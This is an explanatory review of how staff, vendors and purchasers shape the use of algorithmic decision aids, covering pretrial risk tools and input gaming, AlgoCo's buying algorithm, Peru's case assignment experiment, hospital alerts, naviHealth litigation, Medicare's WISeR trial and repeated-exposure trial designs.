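| Holding the hearing | Judge | The final decision | The decision |

Pretrial officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined interviews, to avoid arranging them. Such false reports could have serious consequences. A defendant who is not interviewed gets no score, and a public defender told Riley that a note about a client's failure to cooperate "is used against the client". A study comparing scores with judges' decisions would also omit these defendants.

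Officers who do get an interview may score the same answer differently. One of the tool's questions is whether the defendant has a job. An officer told Riley that anyone working 20 hours a week counted, whether or not they paid tax. A colleague in the same agency said that the minimum was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count. A defendant who worked 25 hours a week would therefore be scored as employed or unemployed depending on which officer did the interview.

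Tools that need no interview have similar problems. The PSA counts past violent convictions, but local criminal codes don't neatly separate violent from nonviolent offences, so someone has to decide which offences count as violent. In one state, some counties received finished PSA scores while others calculated them from raw data with little guidance. A pretrial manager there complained that the state had told counties to fill in the software's fields however made most sense to them.

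Sometimes a form forces the person filling it in to guess. *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures* describes a local police officer, observed from July 2010, who copied paper reports from the field into a mapping system. Some reports gave no type of offence, only the note "susp." The system displayed a list of offences, and after a moment the officer chose "Theft". Later users of the map would see a theft, with no sign that the original report had not mentioned one.

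A pretrial officer can override the Virginia tool's recommendation by recording a different one with a short written reason. A judge who rejects the officer's recommendation may therefore be agreeing with the tool. Under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations. Riley found that written explanations were one way to get around this limit. For example, an officer who disagrees with 40 of 200 recommendations can override 30 and, for the other ten, describe "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances in her report without recording an override. The state would then see an override rate of 15%, although she disagreed with the tool 20% of the time.

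Officers also had very different views about overriding the tool. One believed nobody should do it, while another, in a neighbouring jurisdiction, did it so often that the state asked him about it. Some overrode recommendations to release people charged with rape or child abuse, partly to avoid blame if something went wrong. Another was reluctant to recommend release for homeless people who used heroin every day, because she feared they would die. The tool does not estimate overdose risk, so her override served a different aim from the tool's.

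### Working backwards from the recommendation

Staff can also change the information they enter to get the recommendation they want, instead of overriding the tool. This is called input gaming. One of Riley's pretrial officers described doing this with employment and drug history when a defendant was close to the line between being recommended for release and not. The officer would "go back and play with it" to see whether a different answer changed the result. It usually didn't, but in the few cases where it did, the officer kept the new answer if it seemed legitimate.

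An officer can influence the score without quite lying. The state's manual lists past drug treatment as a possible sign of drug abuse but does not specify how recent it must be, so she could honestly count treatment from 15 years ago or ignore it. This becomes a problem when she chooses after seeing which recommendation each reading leads to, because the score then partly reflects a conclusion she had already reached. The judge may take that score as independent support for her view.

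Officers who change answers to get the score they want can also mislead researchers who compare people on either side of a cut-off. Suppose 40 defendants would score just below the cut-off for a release recommendation and 40 just above it, and that 10 in each group would miss court if released. Officers change the answers for 10 people above the cut-off whom they rightly consider reliable, to move them below it.

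| | Just below the cut-off | Just above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants, with honest answers | 40 | 40 |
| Would miss court | 10 (25%) | 10 (25%) |
| Defendants, after officers change answers | 50 | 30 |
| Would miss court | 10 (20%) | 10 (33%) |

The two groups were alike at first, but their risks now differ by 13 percentage points. A researcher who assumed they were still alike would attribute this difference to the recommendation, even if the recommendation had affected nobody. Before trusting the comparison, researchers can count the people just below and just above the cut-off. It would be odd to find 50 just below and only 30 just above unless somebody had moved some of them.

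An agency can make a tool harder to game by hiding how it works, as Allegheny County did, but staff are then less able to notice faulty data. Kentucky instead calculates PSA scores in state-run call centres, where it is easier to train staff and check their work. But its pretrial officers still write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, which gives them another way to influence the judge. Riley suggests that standardising the scores may only move the variation to a later stage.

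Another option would be to hide only the running result, so that officers had to finalise their answers before they saw the recommendation. An agency could also test for gaming by randomly choosing which officers see the result as they type. A pile-up of scores below the cut-off in that group alone would be strong evidence of gaming, because officers who merely interpreted the questions generously would do so in both groups.

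A standard advice experiment cannot detect any of this because participants do not choose the inputs. Its measure of compliance could count an officer as following every recommendation even if she had chosen several of them herself through the inputs she entered.

### Resistance in newsrooms, courts and police departments

Managers tend to overstate how much their staff rely on data, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), which summarises research by the sociologist Angèle Christin. She spent time in three Paris newsrooms and two in New York from 2011 to 2015, and in 2015 began to study four criminal courts, one French and three American. Her interviewees included editors, reporters, judges, defence lawyers and probation officers.

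Newsroom managers put software on every employee's computer to measure how many people read each article and for how long, and they encouraged writers to watch the figures. Writers in some of the newsrooms did not use it, and some avoided it on principle. One called it "kind of stressful". Many judges and prosecutors likewise did not use the risk scores their courts had adopted. Some criticised the scores openly, including a former prosecutor who said the output was only as good as the input, and that "the input is controversial".

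Newsroom software measures what readers have already done, while a risk score predicts what a defendant will do, so a writer who ignores her traffic figures isn't rejecting a recommendation. The two cases are similar in how professionals respond when managers introduce a tool that seems to intrude on their judgement, more than in how people judge predictions.

Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, compared courts with police work and described two forms of resistance: foot-dragging (complying slowly or doing as little as possible) and data obfuscation (making the data harder for others to use). They attribute the resentment behind both to fears of losing skilled work and being watched more closely by managers.

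People may ignore an algorithm because they fear surveillance, even if they trust its predictions. Riley cites research in which police officers ignored predictions of where crime would occur, and interfered with the antennae on their patrol cars so that managers could not hear their conversations. Officers could think the predictions are accurate and still object to a system that lets a supervisor check where they have been. A more accurate model would not remove that objection, which a department may mistake for distrust of the predictions when it sees that patrols rarely go to the predicted places.

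Brayne and Christin argue that predictive technology moves discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, where people are less accountable for it. In Virginia, for example, pretrial officers decide in a jail or an office whether someone has a history of drug abuse, whereas a judge explains her decision in open court.

A court's routines can also keep judges from using a tool. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020. She argues that individual distrust of the tool cannot explain this. Riley cites her work as evidence that local norms and how information circulates can affect whether staff use a tool. For example, a judge's opinion of algorithms makes little difference if the report arrives too late or nobody in the courthouse ever mentions it.

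Robson (2024), in *Risk Roulette*, similarly argues from observations of pretrial hearings and interviews with prosecutors and defence lawyers that studies of judges' personal characteristics and attitudes leave out the laws, policies and procedures that determine how judges can act on a risk score. Laboratory experiments usually leave these out too. Researchers can measure a judge's attitude to a score in an experiment, but the participant always receives the score, nobody argues about it, and no local rule limits its use.

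### An algorithm that crossed job boundaries

Fashion buyers at a large American online retailer put up little resistance to their new algorithm. *"Rolling Up the Leaf Node" To New Levels of Analysis* (Valentine and Hinds, 2021) and a later conference paper, *The Algorithm and the Org Chart*, report on the same fieldwork at the company, which both call "AlgoCo". One of the researchers worked there as an unpaid programme manager for ten months, starting in 2017. She attended meetings, shadowed a buyer and the planner who did much of the buyer's calculation, and watched buyers test the algorithm. She returned for a month a year later.

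AlgoCo's merchandising department had more than 200 people. Managers divided the season's purchases between teams, such as men's and plus-size clothing, and then between buyers. Each buyer had a number of items to buy and targets to meet, including a "keep rate", the share of shipped items that customers kept. The algorithm recommended which styles each buyer should order and how many of each.

Buyers and data scientists noticed that the recommendations depended on how managers had divided the jobs. In an invented example, one buyer must order 1,000 tops and another 1,000 bottoms. Customers would keep 80% of the first 1,400 tops and 70% of the first 600 bottoms, but only 50% of any further bottoms. If the algorithm plans for each buyer separately, customers keep 800 tops and 620 bottoms, or 71% of the total. If it plans for both together, it recommends 1,400 tops and 600 bottoms, and customers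 keep 77%. Neither buyer could have ordered that plan, because it moves 400 items from the bottoms buyer's order to the tops buyer's.

An experiment on a single buyer could measure how closely she followed the recommendation, but it would not show that the limits of her job had already ruled out a better one.

The better plans at AlgoCo were better according to the algorithm's own predictions, which are weaker evidence than sales. An algorithm that searches more possible plans also has more chances to pick one whose prediction is too optimistic. A plan can also do well on the chosen measure and still be poor. When the buyer of plus-size woven clothing first tested the tool, it recommended spending her whole allocation on one style, which she said "isn't even that good". A data scientist explained that this was to be expected because nobody had instructed the tool to include any variety.

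Buyers also had practical knowledge that the tool did not include. The tool recommended ordering different styles of men's trousers in different leg lengths. The buyer normally bought every style in every length, partly because of how she negotiated with suppliers. The data scientists thought that shorter and taller men might prefer different styles, but they agreed to support her existing practice for the time being.

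Their general solution was to let buyers set conditions. A buyer could require, for example, that one supplier provide 30% of her stock or that bootcut jeans make up 70% of it, and the tool would find the best plan that met her conditions. It would also show the predicted results, so she could see how much she was likely to lose by imposing her preferences.

Adding conditions partly resembles input gaming, since a buyer who knew what she wanted could keep adding them until the tool recommended it, but at AlgoCo everybody knew about the conditions and the system recorded them. Because users can steer a tool this way, its widespread use is poor evidence that they rely on it. AlgoCo's dashboard showed that buyers had broadly adopted the algorithm, but a buyer could use it every day and still order much the same clothes as before.

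The data scientists did not always get their way. Before the fieldwork began, AlgoCo had decided to split up its overloaded women's department. The data scientists wanted to divide it by customers' age, because age predicted the keep rate better than any other customer characteristic. The merchandising executives thought preferences did not differ much by age and preferred to divide it by price. The executives had authority over the department, so AlgoCo divided it by price. This decision about how to divide the work later limited what the algorithm could recommend to each buyer.

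By the end of the study, the company had changed some roles and reporting lines to suit the algorithm and planned to change others. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* attributes the lack of resistance partly to the data scientists, who developed the tool with the buyers and left them in control of their decisions. That explanation fits the fears that Brayne and Christin describe, but a study of one company and one algorithm cannot test it.

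### Assigning cases in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency went further and stopped letting some of its managers assign cases. Managers had always chosen which legal analyst would prepare each case against a firm accused of breaking environmental rules. In 2023, the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts to help clear a large backlog. It also built an algorithm to assign the cases.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. The algorithm randomly divided the cases in each economic sector as evenly as possible, then calculated which ones each analyst had time to complete. It did this 100 times, and the agency used the version with the most cases due to finish by the end of the year. Fifty-six randomly chosen analysts received the algorithm's lists. For the other 39, the researchers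 deleted their lists and had managers assign the same pool of cases as they saw fit. Some cases in both groups also came with suggested completion dates.

| | Managers assigned the cases | The algorithm assigned the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases finished by 31 December 2023 | 44.1% | 37.8% |
| How much likelier experienced analysts were to get a complex case | 15.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Effect of showing a suggested date on finishing in time | +5.3 points | +0.5 points |

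After adjusting for differences between the cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced timely completion by 5.0 percentage points (standard error 2.6). They had registered the opposite prediction in advance. A test based on reshuffling the random assignment gave a *p*-value of 0.07. With an adjustment for sector alone, the estimated reduction was 4.3 points (standard error 4.5). The algorithm probably slowed the work down, but the evidence is not conclusive.

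The researchers' explanation is that managers knew which analysts could handle difficult cases. In the managers' group, analysts with above-median experience were more likely to get complex cases, a pattern that almost disappeared under the algorithm. The fall in timely completion also seemed concentrated among complex cases, although that result was of borderline statistical significance in one analysis and could be due to chance in another.

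Matching by experience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If experienced analysts handled half of all cases, then based on the figures in the table, managers assigned them about 58% of complex cases and the algorithm assigned them about 52%. So only about 6 in every 100 complex cases moved to a less experienced analyst. Even if experienced analysts were 20 percentage points more likely to finish such a case on time, this move would reduce timely completion of complex cases by just over 1 point, compared with an estimated extra loss of about 9 points. Experienced analysts were also no more likely to finish on time overall, after adjustment for other differences.

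Managers may have used other knowledge, such as who wrote well or worked reliably under pressure. That information would be more private than years of experience, which the agency had on file. A better algorithm could have used experience too, except for the 34 analysts the agency had not yet hired when it ran the algorithm in June.

The experiment may also have made managers look better than they usually are, because they had to assign cases to only 39 analysts and could give each one more thought. Judging by fines and appeals, neither method detectably reduced the quality of the work, but the researchers could see these outcomes only for cases that had progressed far enough.

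Suggested dates raised timely completion by about 4 points overall while leaving the decisions with staff. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that the benefit was limited to cases that managers had assigned. The table seems to support this, but the difference between these cases and the others could easily be due to chance. Some of the benefit may also have come from analysts doing cases with dates first and delaying those without.

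None of this is direct evidence about a decision aid, because managers in the algorithm's group had no decision to make. The researchers note that results might differ if managers could override the algorithm's lists. An agency could allow overrides and still review them, much as Zalando screened its managers' discounts.

### How far one site can stand for others

All these organisations were unusual in some way. The AlgoCo researchers chose a company with a record of introducing algorithms successfully. Most of Riley's first interviews were in places that had won grants for reducing their jail populations. The Peruvian agency was training a wave of temporary staff. The findings may therefore not apply to other organisations, even where a study used random assignment.

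A study of a single workplace can show that something happens, but not how common it is across workplaces. If one workplace in 20 had a certain problem, a researcher who picked a workplace at random would have a 5% chance of finding it. Researchers also do not pick at random. They study workplaces that give them access, and they may be more likely to publish surprising findings.

*Judging Risk* found that in 2016, 42% of nonviolent offenders in Virginia whose low scores on the state's sentencing tool made them eligible for an alternative sentence received one. The rate varied very widely between judges and between judicial circuits, so an ethnographer in a single courthouse might have concluded that judges mostly followed the tool or that they mostly ignored it, depending on the courthouse.

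Findings about why an effect occurs may generalise better than findings about its size. Input gaming requires a question that leaves room for judgement, a person who can tell how the answer will affect the result, and a reason for that person to care about the result. Virginia's pretrial officers met all three conditions, and so did some of the Polish job centre clerks. Gaming is likely to be much less common where software copies a defendant's age and convictions directly from official records.

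The conflict at AlgoCo also requires that the best decision in one job depend on decisions in another. The researchers suggest that a similar conflict could arise in sales teams divided by region or engineering teams divided by product. It is less likely in bail courts, where releasing one defendant seldom changes whether a judge should release the next.

Christin's comparison is more persuasive than a study of one newsroom would be, because she found similar strategies in two very different professions. But writers avoided the software in only some of her newsrooms. Knowing why writers in the others didn't avoid it would be as useful as knowing what the newsrooms where they did had in common.

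For case assignment, even the direction of the effect may vary from place to place. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite studies of tax audits in Senegal and environmental inspections in India as evidence that limiting officials' discretion can harm performance. They also cite a study in which workers considered assignment by an algorithm fairer and were more productive under it. The result probably depends on how much managers know about their staff and whether they use that knowledge well or to help their favourites. An agency could find out which applies to its own managers by repeating the Peruvian experiment, which needs only two sets of lists and a random draw.

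## How vendors, purchasers and partner agencies shape use

AlgoCo's buyers could ask for changes to their algorithm because they and its data scientists worked for the same company. Nurses, doctors and insurance reviewers often use an aid that another organisation designed and a third chose or paid for. The designer knows how the aid works, its users know the cases, and the purchaser may know little about either. Each organisation may also gain or lose from different results. For example, when an alert system gives incorrect alerts, the hospital that bought it pays for the nurses' time, not the vendor.

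### A kidney alert that depended on other providers' records

In 2015, England's National Health Service required all its acute hospitals to introduce an electronic alert for acute kidney injury, which is sudden and potentially fatal kidney damage. A national group of biochemists, kidney specialists and laboratory software suppliers had developed the algorithm. *Dismembering organisation* (Bailey, Pierides and colleagues, 2020) describes how two hospitals tried to make the alert work. The three-year study included 37 days of observation and 49 interviews.

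The algorithm compares the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a patient's blood with an earlier result to detect a change. A level of 130 may be normal for one patient and a sharp rise from 80 for another. The national group could specify this comparison, but if a hospital had no earlier result, its staff had to look for one in the records of other health providers. This could take a long time because the providers did not share electronic records.

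One hospital employed two specialist nurses, who could judge whether it was worth searching for a patient's earlier result or whether the patient needed urgent treatment without a search. The other relied on ward staff to notice when an earlier result was missing, which is difficult because the system gives no alert both when a patient's kidneys are healthy and when there is no earlier result.

The hospital with specialist nurses also wrote its own version of the algorithm, accepting more false alarms in order to miss no cases. Bailey and colleagues report that this version eliminated missed cases, but that can be true only of patients whose earlier results were on file. Their article is about how staff organised the work and does not report whether patients did better at either hospital. They also ask who would be accountable if a missed case led to a preventable death. The designers, the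 provider that held the old blood test and the ward staff would each have played a part.

### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Google researchers used retinal photographs from patients in the United States and India to develop an algorithm that checks such photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. A Google Health team led by Emma Beede then observed its use in Thai clinics. According to *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a major finding was that the system could not handle the low-quality photographs taken there, because its developers had trained it on high-quality ones. Distance was also a problem, since patients who needed a referral might have to travel far to see a specialist.

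An accuracy figure based only on usable photographs leaves out the patients whose images are rejected, including those who cannot travel to a specialist. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 patients, and the system rejects 20 of the images and grades 95% of the other 80 correctly. The designer can report 95% accuracy, but only 76 patients get a correct answer that day. If half of the 20 patients with rejected images cannot travel to a specialist, 10 people get no result.

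The designer could let the system accept poorer images, but it would then probably make more mistakes. The right limit on image quality depends partly on how far patients live from a specialist, which local nurses know better than an engineer in another country. *AI in the "Real World"* argues that studying the clinics' routines and consulting nurses and patients before the launch would have prevented these failures. That seems right about the photographs, which observers could have checked in a few days, but consultation alone would not have reduced the distance to a specialist.

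### Epic's sepsis model and the vendor's accuracy figures

A hospital that buys a prediction model can rely on the vendor's accuracy figures or test the model on its own patients. Epic, an American vendor of electronic record systems, offers a model that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals have introduced it.

Researchers usually report such a model's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of Epic's first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical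 Decision Support* found that five of Epic's models, including this one, performed worse and less consistently in outside tests than Epic had reported.

The first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model used the same fixed formula in every hospital. The second, released in November 2022, trains on each hospital's own data, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Results varied considerably between institutions, and the model still produced many alerts, most of them false, as expected for a fairly uncommon condition.

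The new range looks much better than the old one, but the tests covered different hospitals and did not all define sepsis in the same way. The results also depend on which scores researchers count. The model scores each patient repeatedly, and many researchers judge it by the patient's highest score. If a patient's score rises only after doctors suspect sepsis and start antibiotics, these researchers will still count it as a success unless they discard late scores. The second version uses data on the drugs that patients receive, so some of its high scores may reflect what the doctors already suspect.

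When a model is trained locally, the purchaser takes on some of the designer's work, including testing the model. This is hard for a small hospital because it has few cases to test on. If 5% of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the hospital has 50 cases. If the model catches 35 of them (70%), its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. Small hospitals could pool their results, but they would be combining results from slightly different models, since each was trained at a different hospital.

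### Mortgage lenders and the companies that buy their loans

Financial incentives can lead one organisation's staff to follow another's score, even when they are free to disagree with it. American mortgage lending has worked this way since the 1990s. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, supply software that assesses an application and reports whether the loan qualifies for approval or needs human review.

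The lender still decides whether to lend. But if a loan officer wants to approve an applicant the software did not, she may have to meet stricter requirements before her employer can sell the loan. Otherwise, her employer must keep the loan and bear the risk of default. When the software approves an applicant, the buyer may excuse the lender from some responsibility for judging the borrower's credit. Lenders therefore take on less risk by agreeing with the software than by disagreeing, much like judges who could share the blame for a release with Kentucky's legislature.

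### naviHealth's predictions of how long patients will stay

American health insurers have an interest in shorter nursing facility stays because they pay for them. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, lets private companies provide its benefits through plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans cover a stay in a skilled nursing facility after hospital if the patient needs daily skilled care. naviHealth manages such stays for several insurers, including UnitedHealth, whose parent company bought naviHealth in 2020. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long she will stay.

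Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises their allegations that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, required employees to follow it or risk dismissal, and knew that patients won over 90% of appeals against denied claims. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, adds in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, but if the target applied to the average stay, staff would have more room in individual cases.

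UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict software decides coverage. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators may approve care, but only its doctors, about 122 of them, may deny it, and they do so without relying on nH Predict. According to the filing, coordinators use the predictions to plan patients' discharge and to help set the dates for reviewing whether a stay should continue, but they make the final decision on those dates using their own clinical judgement.

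Even on this account, the software could affect coverage through the timing of reviews. Suppose each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending a stay. A patient whose coordinator schedules reviews on days 8, 11, 14 and 17 has a 34% chance of losing her cover too early (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). If the first review is on day 17, the chance is 10%. A prediction of a short stay could therefore put a patient at greater risk even if the doctor who signs the denial never sees it. Nothing made public establishes that this happened, and federal rules require periodic assessments anyway.

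In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let two contract claims continue. These concern UnitedHealth's written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true, and in the February ruling it had to assume that they were.

In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the purpose of the nH Predict software, the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff (*Order*, 2026). The order left open whether nH Predict determines coverage. On 1 September, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The court had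 not yet decided whether the case could go ahead on behalf of all affected patients.

### What successful appeals can show

Many people have repeated the lawsuit's figure as a "90% error rate" for the algorithm. But the lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That would be two appeals per 1,000 denials, from which readers can infer almost nothing about the other 998.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* has since provided better figures, covering requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurance organisations reviewed denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those denials and won 95% of the appeals, so insurers reversed about 17% of all their denials. The error rate would be 17% if all the other denials were correct, and 95% if they were as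 weak as the appealed ones. Some reversals may also have followed new paperwork that the first reviewer hadn't seen.

naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 9% for other contractors and 11% for insurers that did the work themselves. Patients won 97% of their appeals against its denials. These figures are a reason to look closely at naviHealth, but they are poor evidence about nH Predict. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using the software for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspectors' data. The contractors may also have received different kinds of patients.

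The March 2026 order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. Because UnitedHealth introduced both together, we can't tell from this increase which of them mattered. A contractor with stricter staff and no algorithm might have produced the same rise.

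### Paying reviewers a share of the savings

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required doctors to get approval before a procedure. On 1 January 2026, it began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private companies, one per state, use AI and clinical staff to review approval requests for more than a dozen procedures. Doctors can skip the request, but a contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

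The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had reason to want more checks. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites research showing that average spending per use of skin substitutes, one of the products covered, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

CMS pays the contractors a percentage of the savings. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes three safeguards in the official rules. A human clinician must review every denial, a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and poor scores on quality measures reduce its pay.

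The second safeguard is weak if few patients appeal. Suppose a contractor earns 10% of the price of each $10,000 procedure it stops, or $1,000. Suppose also that patients appeal 18% of wrongful denials, the rate for all denials in the inspectors' data, and win every time. The contractor would still earn an average of $820 per wrongful denial. A flat fee for each review would remove this incentive, but also the reward for finding real waste. The quality measures could help, provided they detect wrongful denials that nobody appeals.

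Between January and March 2026, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about problems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained the letters through a lawsuit, and Hanson summarises them.

| Contractor | Problem that CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes |
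| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to patients or doctors | Blamed a late start and technical faults, which it said did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denial | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal not working after an extended deadline | None in the released records |

Most of these are administrative failures, which would have delayed care even with perfect predictions. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received within about two weeks. Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, for EFF, that an earlier release of about 1,000 pages shows widespread delays and denials and includes reports of harm to patients. Hanson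 notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports this alongside an estimate by federal and company officials that only 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt. Both statements can be true, because a person may have rejected the other 38%, or the paperwork may have been incomplete. But software that can only approve requests may still influence denials. A clinician who knows it has already approved the easy cases may be more suspicious of the rest, and that suspicion may be unwarranted if the software held a request back only because a form was missing.

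In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The office also concluded that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the contractors. That conclusion describes the programme's legal structure and does not establish that AI made the decisions.

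In June, a committee of the House of Representatives approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal WISeR. In November 2026 the programme was still running, under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December. CMS plans to continue it until the end of 2031.

### Which of these effects experiments have tested

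None of the studies of kidney alerts, eye screening, sepsis or insurance described here randomly varied who designed the aid, who paid for it or what the reviewers earned. The closest experimental evidence on payment comes from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who found that people paid to agree with a program followed it more. But those participants were individuals with small bonuses, while a contractor can also change staffing, deadlines and the software itself.

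The evidence on accuracy is stronger than the evidence on incentives. Outside tests of the sepsis model measured how well its scores ranked real patients, and repeating the tests in several hospitals showed that the results varied. The tests did not measure whether the alerts changed how nurses and doctors treated patients. A hospital could find that out by switching the alerts on in randomly chosen wards.

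Researchers could use WISeR as a natural experiment, comparing its six states with others before and after January 2026 to estimate the whole programme's effect on spending and waiting times. This could not separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the payment rule and the approval requirement, because all three began together. Comparing the contractors would not help much either, since each works in a different state and CMS pays them all the same way.

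To isolate the effect of the payment rule, CMS could randomly assign requests within a state to two teams of reviewers who use the same software, one paid a flat fee and the other a share of the savings. Independent doctors would then re-examine a random sample of both teams' decisions without knowing which team made them. The sample would need to include approvals, because a flat fee might make reviewers too willing to accept wasteful procedures.

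## How use changes with repetition and experience

Many laboratory experiments on decision aids last a single session, while nurses and insurance reviewers may work with the same aid for years. Over that time they can learn which kinds of case it gets wrong and rely on it less for those. They may also fall into the habit of accepting whatever it recommends, or stop looking at it because the first few weeks of alerts were useless. If they rarely judge cases without it, they may get worse at doing so. A single session can't show which of these will happen, and its result can be misleading about long-term use. People with diabetes who repeatedly chose insulin doses reacted to an algorithm's errors quite differently from volunteers who chose once.

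Researchers seldom check whether an aid's effect changes with repeated use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, nearly all of them randomised, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 (18.6%) measured this or whether the effect lingered after people lost the aid. The median number of decisions per participant was 28, which a radiologist might make in a morning. These counts are approximate, because an AI tool found the papers and drafted the summaries, which a single researcher then corrected.

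### Four effects of repeated exposure

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects by comparing how people would decide the same case after different histories. The accuracy figures in this table are invented.

| Earlier cases | Current case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | Without the aid | 70% |
| Without the aid | With the aid | 78% |
| With the aid | With the aid | 74% |
| With the aid | Without the aid | 66% |

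The immediate effect is the difference the aid makes to someone who has never used it, here a gain of 8 points (78 − 70). The habituation effect is the difference earlier use makes to someone who has the aid now, a loss of 4 points (74 − 78). Their sum is the global effect, a gain of 4 points from always having the aid instead of never having it (74 − 70). The skilling effect is the difference earlier use makes to someone who has just lost the aid, also a loss of 4 points (66 − 70).

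An organisation that knew only the global effect would not see that half of the initial benefit had disappeared. Wang and Baiocchi suggest responding to such a decline with further training, or by showing advice only where people are likely to find it helpful. If an aid did harm at first and became useful later, they suggest that staff practise with it before using it on real cases. The four effects do not explain why people changed, because users who accept too much advice and users who ignore too much can both produce a negative habituation effect. The researchers therefore also recommend interviews.

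Results can change over time for reasons unrelated to experience with the aid, such as a change in the patients. If people who first get the aid in January gain 8 points and others who first get it in June gain only 5, habit cannot explain the 3-point drop, because neither group had used the aid before.

### Trials that switch the aid on and off

In 52 of the 274 trials, the researchers randomly chose which cases came with the aid, much as Dane County did with its printouts. The same person therefore decides cases with and without the aid, and using it on one case may change how she handles the next one without it.

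Suppose that people who see the aid in half their cases experience half the effect of constant exposure. In the example, they would be right in 76% of cases with the aid and 68% without it. The trial's estimated gain would be 8 points, twice the true global effect. Half of the exaggeration comes from people not having fully got used to the aid, and half from their unaided decisions having already got worse.

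In Dane County, Imai and colleagues looked for signs that a printout in one case had affected the judge's later decisions. They found none but, according to Wang and Baiocchi, acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect an effect.

Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error for three simple patterns of behaviour, all of which assume that exposure leaves unaided decisions unchanged. In one, people agree with the aid more often as they use it more. In a long trial, the gap between the estimated and the true global effect approaches

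−(1 − *p*)(2*m* − 1)*b*

where *p* is the share of cases with the aid, *m* is the share of its recommendations that are right, and *b* is the increase in agreement that constant exposure causes. If *p* is 0.5, *m* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, the trial understates the effect by 8 percentage points.

The researchers call this pattern automation bias, but in their model it improves decisions whenever the aid is right more than half the time. The model makes people equally likely to agree with right and wrong recommendations, so they have no skill at catching errors to begin with, and automation bias cannot weaken it. The model illustrates well how repeated use can distort a trial, but it is a poor guide to the harm from automation bias.

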